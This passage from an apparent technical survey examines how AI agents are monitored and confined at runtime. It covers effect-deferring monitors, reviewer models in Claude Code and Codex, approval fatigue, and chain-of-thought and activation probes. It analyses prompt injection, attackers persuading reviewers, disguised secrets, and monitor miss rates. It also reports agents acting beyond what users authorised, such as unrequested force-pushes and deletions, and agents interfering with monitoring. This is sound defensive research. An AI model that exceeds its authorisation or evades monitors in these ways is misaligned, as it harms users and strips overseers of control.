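The prototype sorts requests by type. It assumes that the agent needs the reply when a request fetches something but doesn't need it when a request changes something. This is only a rough guide. A request to start a new job changes the cluster, but the agent may need the job's identifier from the reply, and a stub can't supply it.

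### Running ahead on provisional results

After the first deferral, the agent's later work may depend on a file or reply that never becomes real. Kairos therefore groups the effects that follow into a speculative scope and decides on them together. It must decide before any held effect, or anything derived from a stub, leaves the virtual machine. If it releases them, the staged files replace the real ones and the stalled requests go out. Otherwise the monitor discards both.

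For Maria's job, the monitor could hold the request to cancel abc123 and give the agent a stub that reports success. It could then see whether the agent submits a corrected version of the job before it deletes anything. But the cluster hasn't changed, so if the agent lists the jobs again, abc123 will still be running. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, recognised this difficulty in an earlier system for trying out untrusted software. A proxy that holds back writes has to answer later reads as if the writes had happened, so it has to imitate the service behind it. They built such a proxy for files and left email and the web to future work.

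Discarding the changes doesn't remove them from the agent's memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes the same problem in sandboxes that restore files but not running programs, whose memory may still hold file contents that no longer exist on disk. After a refusal, an agent's conversation may still show that a request succeeded when it was never sent. Kairos treats the agent as a sealed unit and can't edit its conversation, so it sends a notice that lists the withheld effects and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task.

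The wait can also end too soon, because the prototype can keep only one scope open. A second effect that needs to be held forces a decision on the first. If Alice's agent copied another file from an untrusted page before saving its changes, Kairos might have to decide on the hook before the hook had run.

### Tracing values from outside

The policy depends on where values came from, but the monitor can't follow a value through the model. It instead compares what goes out with what came in. The set *T* contains the values from trusted sources, such as the user's task, if the operator trusts it, and the policy itself. The set *S* contains fragments of everything the agent has read from sensitive sources. A value *x* counts as trusted only if

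norm(*x*) = norm(*t*) for some *t* in *T*,

where norm converts text to lower case and removes spaces. An effect counts as sensitive if a fragment in *S* appears anywhere inside it, such as a key embedded in a web address. The tests differ because their errors have different consequences. Failing to recognise a trusted value causes an unnecessary deferral, while failing to recognise a secret may let it out.

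A request containing only public data goes out immediately if Alice's task names the web address, but the monitor defers it if the address came from an email.

In Maria's case, if the job list is trusted, it would add both abc123 and abc124 to *T*, so the policy would allow cancelling either one. If the list is untrusted, the monitor would defer the request, but waiting is unlikely to reveal which job she meant.

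Matching also fails when a value changes on its way through the agent. Hempel and colleagues assume that an agent may follow planted instructions completely but doesn't deliberately disguise values. If an agent did disguise a secret, the secret could pass both checks on its way to an approved destination. Treating every effect as derived from everything the agent had read would make this assumption unnecessary, but it would bring back label explosion. Matching also treats an attacker's value as trusted if it happens to be identical to a trusted one.

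### Confinement and authorisation

A decision oracle rules on the deferred effects. In the tests it was a separate language model with no tools, but it could be a person or another policy engine. It receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the origin of their values and the trace that led to them. This input includes the untrusted content, so an attacker can try to persuade the oracle.

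Kairos limits the damage by letting the oracle release only effects that the policy has deferred. The oracle can never overturn a refusal. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

Three guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile and the oracle makes bad decisions:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
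- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

Together these confine the agent. This assumes that the agent has no other way out and that the monitor and the host computer work correctly. It also assumes that the company running the agent's model doesn't cooperate with the attacker, because the monitor logs the traffic to that company but lets all of it through. The threat model excludes covert channels (hidden ways of signalling) and escapes from the virtual machine.

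Confinement does not make the decisions correct, since a monitor that released everything would satisfy all three guarantees. Correct authorisation depends on the policy, the value matching and the oracle, and Hempel and colleagues measure it rather than prove it.

### Effects that cannot wait

When the agent needs a reply from outside, the monitor has to decide with the evidence it has. Jana and colleagues call this "a generally unsolvable problem" for any sandbox. TxBox could block network access, which might stop a program from working, or allow it, in which case a later rollback would restore only the local computer. Distributed transactions, in which both ends agree to undo their changes, don't help if the attacker controls the other end.

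Some outside effects can be remedied afterwards, even if the monitor can't delay them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The agent needs real answers from the companies, so Atomix makes the reservations immediately. It holds the email until the bookings are settled, because an email can't be recalled once sent. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

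In a test of this gate, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. But someone has to classify each tool correctly beforehand, and cancelling a hotel booking doesn't fully undo it, because the hotel has seen the reservation and may charge a fee. Some effects, such as revealing a secret, cannot be undone at all.

Restoring the local files does not shut down a server that the agent has rented from a cloud provider. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that the rollback system would have to send the provider a separate command to do that. The system would therefore need to know how to reverse every kind of request it allowed.

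*TomasuLLM* (2026) lets agents run ahead to save time rather than to improve security. Agents can't run ahead on calls whose effects it cannot capture, and have to make those calls in the normal order.

An enforcement layer can also pause the agent. In Anthropic's developer tools, a permission check can return "defer", which ends the agent's turn so the call can resume later. This gives a person time to respond and avoids the need for stubs. But a paused agent produces no new evidence, so a pause would not have revealed the hook's purpose.

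### Holding effects at the gateway

An operator can also hold back the effects of an agent's actions at the tool gateway, where calls still have names and arguments. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon keeps file changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results each one depends on. It checks all the changes and messages together before releasing any.

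Collecting effects also reveals when an agent does too much of something it is allowed to do. In another case, a cleanup command deletes files in a folder where the agent has permission to delete them. Cordon checks the complete set of deletions before any is final, and aborts because there are too many. The same method could catch an agent that tried to cancel forty jobs, if the cancellations could wait.

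Cordon caught all 45 risky workflows in its test before they took effect. Simplified versions of existing defences caught 14 in time and detected another five only after the damage. But Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. Cordon also needs a description of what each tool reads and changes. It rejects tools without one or records that their effects fell outside its control. Kairos can confine an agent without such descriptions, but a file path or web request gives it less information than a named tool call would.

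GitHub uses a simpler form of deferral in a product that runs agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read the repository's current state, but a buffer holds its changes until it exits. Fixed checks then limit the types and number of changes, for example to three pull requests (proposed code changes), and remove secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further job that looks for prompt injection and malicious code before any changes take effect. This approach suits tasks the agent can usually finish without a reply, such as proposing a bug fix, but it wouldn't work if the agent had to open an issue and then respond to the answer.

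### When circumstances change during the wait

A held effect can go out of date. If Alice edits a file while the agent's version is waiting, releasing that version could overwrite her work. Sun and colleagues concluded that no system can guarantee an automatic merge unless it delays or blocks other programs. The remaining choices are to run the task again or have someone resolve the conflict by hand.

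Approval can also be withdrawn before an agent acts on it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the fix. In 12 runs, the owner withdrew approval before publication. A service that checked only whether the target had changed published all 12 fixes, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication published none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the stricter service, the agent then published to a test site that had its own approval, as its instructions allowed.

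The final check has to consider all the evidence together. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner grants approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. Approval 3 remains active. A service that checks separately for an active approval and for evidence matching version 8 will find the first in approval 3 and the second in approval 4, although no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, requires a single complete justification for the exact effect.

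If the approval and the ticket belong to different services, one could change while the other is being checked. CommitGate handles this by having the approval service issue a single-use reservation that expires. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same operation that changes the ticket. A request that was legitimate when it was made can therefore be refused after a long wait.

### Kairos on three benchmarks

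Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, and on AutoDojo, a benchmark in which the attacker adapts to the defence. GPT-4.1 was the oracle in every row below. The first figure in each pair is for the undefended agent and the second is for Kairos.

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
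| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 59.8% → 69.5% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 76.5% | 87.0% → 84.6% |
| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 2.4% | 24.6% → 34.0% | 29.8% → 32.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | Not reported | 66.7% → 65.3% |

Each configuration was run only once, so the small differences in benign utility may be noise. The reductions in attack success are much larger and appear with every agent. On AgentDojo, Kairos also increased the number of tasks agents completed under attack, partly because its refusal notices directed them back to the user's request. The undefended figures for the last two benchmarks come from the benchmarks' own publications instead of a new run.

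With GPT-4.1 as the agent on AgentDojo, the policy released 83% of effects in benign runs and 72% under attack without consulting the oracle. In benign runs, the oracle refused only one of the effects that reached it. The strict version, which refuses whatever the policy would have deferred, was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of benign tasks and 34.7% of user tasks under attack.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of waiting, because the strict version removes both the delay and the oracle. Some, perhaps most, of the recovered utility may come from having a model compare each effect with the user's request, which it could do without delay. A version that consulted the oracle immediately would separate the two, but Hempel and colleagues don't report one. They also acknowledge that none of the benchmarks includes an attack made of individually legitimate steps. The hook is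 such an attack, so the results don't cover the case that best explains the design.

The benchmarks don't test the virtual machine boundary either, because their tools are simulated. An adapter converted each tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policy specified which tools were reversible and which argument was the destination. A deployed Kairos would receive file operations and network requests without those labels, so it might have to defer more effects and rely on the oracle to interpret them. The security results are therefore evidence about the decision procedure but not about the confinement guarantees, which are based on the design.

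The overhead measurements did use the real boundary for file and network operations. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is small compared with the time a model takes to reply. On AgentDojo, consulting the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in benign runs and 33.6% under attack.

A smaller oracle may be enough, although the evidence is limited. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as both agent and oracle let no attacks through, but benign utility fell from 81.2% to 68.8%, a difference of two of the set's 16 user tasks.

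### Tasks that depend on held effects

Kairos lost about a third of the undefended agent's utility under attack on AgentDyn because later steps often needed the real result of an effect it was holding. For example, a bank may email a one-time password after it receives a payment request. If the monitor holds the request, the bank never sends the password, and the agent searches the inbox for a message that doesn't exist. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held effect and 62% when they continued past two or more.

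Each approval from the oracle covers only one effect, so Kairos defers the next effect that uses the same untrusted value, and the oracle has to read a longer trace each time. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting an approval cover later effects that have the same origin and destination. This would first require an exact definition of when two values share an origin, which text matching can't provide.

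Waiting also doesn't help when the user has told the agent to take its instructions from a document. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and asked the agent to do whatever some content said. The attacks that still got past Kairos were of this type. The oracle treated the attacker's instructions in the document as authorised because the user had told the agent to follow that document.

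Progent let through about as many attacks as Kairos on the same benchmark, so Kairos had no clear security advantage there. Hempel and colleagues treat their 8.8% as a lower bound because AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt worked, while their threat model allows for an attacker who knows the policy and the oracle.

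## What should a reviewing model be allowed to read?

The oracle in Kairos has to read untrusted text, because the history behind a held effect includes whatever the agent has read. Any model that judges an agent's actions has the same problem. Unlike a fixed rule, a reviewing model can work out that "cancel my job" probably doesn't cover a colleague's job, but it needs the conversation to do so. The agent wrote part of that conversation, and strangers may have written the files and web pages that appear in it.

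Two widely used coding agents give their reviewing models different information. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of the calls. In OpenAI's Codex, the Auto-review feature gives the reviewing model some of the agent's prose and some of the results.

### Approval fatigue

Both reviewers replace a person who clicks "approve". Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request.

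Frequent requests also lead people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Many had rules covering a whole interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

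Anthropic tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The reviewing model then judged the same commands.

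| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start.

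The study is good evidence that people miss a lot when they approve requests one after another, although these testers had less to lose than someone working on their own code. It is weaker evidence about the reviewing model, because Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the harder cases in practice are plausible steps that go a little too far.

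Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, there was harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

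### Which actions reach the reviewer

In Anthropic's design, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, for example one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them through version control.
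3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes outside the project.

The second tier saves time, but it lets some harmful changes through without review, such as the weakened password check that Tether can't detect either. The reviewer receives such an edit only as part of the history, if a later action such as a commit triggers a review.

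For an action in the third tier, the model is first told to err on the side of blocking and to answer in one word. If it finds no problem, the action runs. Otherwise the model receives the same text again and is told to reason carefully, and its second answer decides whether the action runs. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer.

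| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass reviews only the actions that the first pass flagged, and it can release them. It can therefore reduce false blocks, but it cannot reduce misses and may add to them.

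The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. An employee refused each action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is much larger and includes many disguised attempts, but generated attacks may not resemble real ones.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so after a false block it usually needs one retry. Retrying also gives a misdirected agent another chance to get past the reviewer, so auto mode stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and hands the decision to the user.

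### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted inadequate evidence of consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The request was relevant but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

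The reviewer already had the relevant messages in these cases. It misjudged what they authorised, so a longer transcript would not obviously have helped.

Under the later rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of Claude Code's documentation, the user's consent clears a block only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. Restrictions are easier to create. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met.

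Some blocks apply even if the user consents. By default, the reviewer must block the agent from sending private data to an outside destination, whatever the user says. To send the data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, but it still has to detect that data is leaving.

Under these rules, "cancel my job" doesn't authorise deleting abc123, but "cancel abc123" does. If the agent asks "Shall I cancel abc123?" and the user replies "yes", the reviewer sees the reply but not the question, because the question is part of the agent's prose. The reply alone doesn't identify the action or the job, so the user may have to repeat both.

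A restriction may also be lost when the harness shortens the session, as in Santos-Grueiro's experiments, because the reviewer reads it from the conversation at every check. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the command outright. Anthropic's August results come from other test sets, so they don't show whether the stricter standard has brought down the 17%.

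### The text that Anthropic removes

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. For example, an agent might wrongly claim that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also removes the descriptions that accompany tool calls and keeps only the part that will run. It removes tool results because they are the main way planted text enters the conversation.

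The reviewer can often judge an action without reading the material that prompted it. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. Without reading the file, the reviewer can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords to a stranger.

Anthropic tested two other versions of the reviewer's input.

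| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, agent's prose and tool results | Worse performance on the overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but blocked actions that users had plainly requested |

The second result occurs because a reviewer without the user's messages can't distinguish a force-push that the user requested from one that the agent decided on alone. A cautious reviewer blocks both, which reduces misses and increases false blocks. The version with only tool calls was therefore stricter, but no better at telling requested actions from unrequested ones.

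The first result is more surprising because the removed text includes facts that should be useful, such as the list of jobs on the cluster. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence over the decision. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures for either version. If the comparison used the same 52 actions, a small difference could be due to chance.

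### Why more text can make decisions worse

The first result doesn't contradict Ray's theorem that extra information never worsens the best possible trade-off, because the theorem is about an ideal rule. A language model can't reliably ignore a paragraph in its prompt, even when instructed to, but deleting the paragraph guarantees that it has no influence.

The theorem also assumes a fixed source of information. When the monitored agent writes part of the input, it can tailor that part to the reviewer. An ideal reviewer would still do no worse with the agent's text than without it, because it could choose a rule that ignores the text. A real reviewer that has learned to rely on honest explanations will make more mistakes when the explanations are false, as most models did in Ray's test with false claims of approval.

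A simple calculation shows when extra text is worth reading. Suppose that, at the same rate of false blocks, a reviewer misses a fraction *m*₀ of forbidden calls without the text, *m*₁ with accurate text and *m*₂ with misleading text. If misleading text accompanies a share *s* of the forbidden calls, reading it reduces misses only when

(1 − *s*)*m*₁ + *s* *m*₂ < *m*₀, or equivalently *s* < (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁),

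assuming that *m*₁ is the smallest of the three rates and *m*₂ the largest. With invented values of 17% for *m*₀, 10% for *m*₁ and 60% for *m*₂, the limit is 14%.

An agent's explanations could easily exceed that limit even without an attack. An overeager agent usually makes a forbidden call because it has misread the situation, so its explanation is likely to be wrong in these cases. An attacker who controls the agent can make the explanation misleading every time. If neither the agent nor an attacker can influence the text, *s* should be close to zero, and the text only has to be accurate, relevant and short enough for the model to use.

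### Facts from sources the agent does not control

A red-team exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supports adding this kind of context. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then changed the reviewer, and Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received.

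The main change gave the reviewer more facts about its environment, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained uncommitted work. Anthropic also added rules about where different kinds of data may go. On the separate set, the new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%.

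The result on the separate set is more convincing, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. But the exercise didn't test the new facts separately from the new rules. Anthropic also reports no false-block rate for the exercise, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions in general.

A reviewer most clearly benefits from a trusted fact when judging a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. The command is harmless if there are none but may otherwise destroy a day's work, and the reviewer can't tell which from the command alone. Before such a command runs, Claude Code checks the repository itself and tells the reviewer whether there is uncommitted work. The check includes new files that Git isn't yet tracking, even if the repository is configured to hide them. Because the reviewer receives only the answer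 to this one question, there is little room for planted text.

Some facts have to come from users and administrators, such as which repositories, domains and storage their organisation trusts. If they don't provide this information, the reviewer trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it when the session began. The agent can't make a destination trusted by adding it later. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean that the reviewer lacks this context.

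The reviewer ignores descriptions stored in the project's own settings, because a downloaded repository could otherwise supply its own permissions. But it does read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This file may also come with the repository, so a malicious project can still put text in front of the reviewer.

The agent can safely supply context if another component limits it to what it declares. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access by default. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the reviewer judges the list together with the command. If the reviewer approves, the sandbox opens those hosts for that command only. The agent gains nothing by leaving a host off the list, because the command then can't connect to it. InkTag used the same principle when it checked an untrusted operating system's reports against memory.

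Similarly, the reviewer blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the reviewer's input. The agent can try again with the full path written out, so the reviewer can judge what the command will delete.

The reviewer normally allows the agent to delete a cluster job that the agent created earlier in the same session. If the agent chose the job's name, the reviewer can match the creation and deletion calls. But if the cluster assigned the identifier abc123, that identifier appeared only in a tool result, which Claude Code removes when it sends the review request itself. The reviewer then can't link the deletion to the job's creation. An operator can fix this with a hook, a small program that runs after a tool call and can add a note to the reviewer's input, such as "This session created abc123." The hook should pass on only the identifier, since copying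 the whole result would expose the reviewer to any text planted in it.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies first on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in specified folders and run local commands, all without network access. To do more, it must request permission, and Auto-review judges the request in the user's place. The requests listed in OpenAI's *Auto-review* include running a command outside the sandbox, editing files in other folders and visiting a new website.

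This leaves relatively few decisions for the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

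The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. Codex leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks to find missing facts, though it rarely does.

For the request to delete abc123, this reviewer might read the job list and notice that the job belongs to a colleague. Claude Code's reviewer couldn't learn this from the list. But other people may have written the job names, so the list could also contain text meant to influence the reviewer. When the reviewer checks for itself, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, but it still can't assume that what it finds is trustworthy.

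Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning, as the reviewer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data | Refused 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | Refused at least one action in 96.1% of the runs |

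The first row treats the user's approval as correct. If users approve requests without reading them, Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the 0.9% it refused, and some of its approvals may have been mistakes the users also made. The injection result falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of those misses to actions that weren't serious enough to block, and report that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The MonitoringBench figure is also lenient, because a refusal would count even if it came after the harmful step.

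The 90.3% can't be compared with Claude Code's 83% on overeager actions, because the first comes from synthetic data and the second from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also give no results for a reviewer without tool outputs, so their tests don't show whether reading them helps.

OpenAI's red-teaming found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, so Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a security guarantee. They also warn that it doesn't review harmful actions inside the sandbox, where the agent can act without asking for approval.

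### A test of both products

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The test had 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run 10 times, for 720 attempts per configuration. The attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the comparison.

| Agent | Attack success with permission checks off | Attack success with the reviewing model |
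|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off, so Claude Code's zero is very little evidence that withholding tool results from the reviewer helped.

The Codex figures are more informative. Attacks succeeded about 31% as often with Auto-review as with full access, which suggests a much higher miss rate than OpenAI's own 99.3% result implies. However, the two tests covered different attacks. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser tools, and Auto-review judges only the calls that need approval, so some harmful calls may never have reached it. The test therefore can't distinguish harmful calls that Auto-review wrongly approved from those it never reviewed.

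Both products have changed since then. Anthropic now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewer, and in many sessions its servers run the review. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI also changed how it checks its coding agents' work. Two of the company's assignments had shown that agents could interfere with monitoring.

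None of these results settles how much a reviewer should read. To settle it, researchers would need to have the same model judge the same actions with different parts of the history removed. They would then need to report misses and false blocks for each version. Anthropic's comparison of inputs comes closest, but without its figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much the agent's prose and the tool results each contributed to the decline.

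## Does reading the agent's reasoning or internal activity close the gap?

Claude Code withholds the agent's prose from its reviewer so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. But that prose may also contain context that exists nowhere else. Most current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Before deleting abc123, the agent might have written that two jobs had similar names and that it was picking the closer one. A monitor that read this could work out that the deletion was based on a guess. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token, are even closer than the text to whatever produced the choice.

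### Where control proposals place the monitor

AI control proposals are plans for using a model safely even if it is working against its overseers. They can't trust the model's account of itself, so they have to specify what the monitor reads, when the monitor acts and which model does the judging.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises its May 2026 report, lists four places to look for evidence. Three apply to any agent. The fourth is the messages that agents send each other, which matter when a main agent instructs a subagent.

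| What the monitor reads | What it could learn about deleting abc123 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The call and the calls before it | A guess and an explicit request can look the same |
| Written reasoning | That the agent chose between two similar names | The agent may leave out the part that matters |
| Activations | A score for some property, such as harmful content | Developers need labelled examples of the property and access to the model's computation |

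A monitor that acts before a call takes effect can block it or have the model produce another one. It can read the reasoning and activations in time because both exist before the call leaves the harness, but the review delays the work. A monitor that acts afterwards has time to review the whole session, and can then undo the reversible effects and help investigators with the rest.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it should be able to follow anything the agent does. But if training has given the agent a goal of its own, the copy probably has the same goal. Even without such a goal, the copy is likely to misread "cancel my job" in the same way. A weaker model that developers have better reason to trust avoids some of this risk but may not understand a more capable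 agent's work. In Ray's paired cases, the smallest reviewer gained nothing from context that greatly helped a larger one.

### What written reasoning adds

An agent's reasoning can help distinguish histories that lead to identical calls. An agent that is following planted text may mention the instruction it found in a log, and an overeager agent may note that the user probably wouldn't mind. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing AI companies and other organizations, recommends reading reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. It also calls the method imperfect and fragile, and recommends that developers use it alongside other methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

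Researchers can measure the difference an agent's reasoning makes by showing a monitor the same kind of run with and without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with agents that had a side task as well as a main one. It counted how often the agents completed the side task without the monitor flagging the run.

Claude Code's decision to remove the agent's prose may seem to conflict with these results, but it depends on what the monitor does with the text. A line of reasoning that reveals a guess is evidence against the action, and an agent has little to gain by inventing it. A line that states the user's approval is evidence for the action, and an agent that has misread the conversation will write it sincerely. A cautious design would therefore let reasoning add blocks but never remove them. Suppose one check reads only the action, a separate check reads the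 reasoning, and the enforcement layer blocks the call if either objects. Then

*m*(both) = P(both checks miss | forbidden) ≤ *m*(action check alone).

Misleading reasoning can at worst make the second check useless, and the monitor still catches what it would have caught without the reasoning. However, the second check adds its own false blocks to the first's. The guarantee no longer holds if a single reviewer reads everything in one prompt, because persuasive reasoning could then change how the reviewer judges the action.

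### A probe inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations instead of text. Let ψₜ be the list of activations at token *t*, taken from some or all of the model's layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · ψₜ + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit *w* and *b* on examples with known labels. The model computes the activations anyway, so the extra cost is tiny. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

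The probe was built for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This job differs from judging tool calls, but it had its own context gap. The previous generation judged the model's output separately from the user's input, and some harmful outputs looked innocent without the request that produced them. A classifier that read the two together had about half the rate of serious vulnerabilities in tests by hired attackers, but it used 50% more computation.

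The final version, which Cunningham and colleagues designed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, recovers that cost.

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic goes this far.
3. The system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

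Scoring a reply as it is generated is hard because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so a single odd token could not trigger a refusal. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe incurred almost no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless.

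| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
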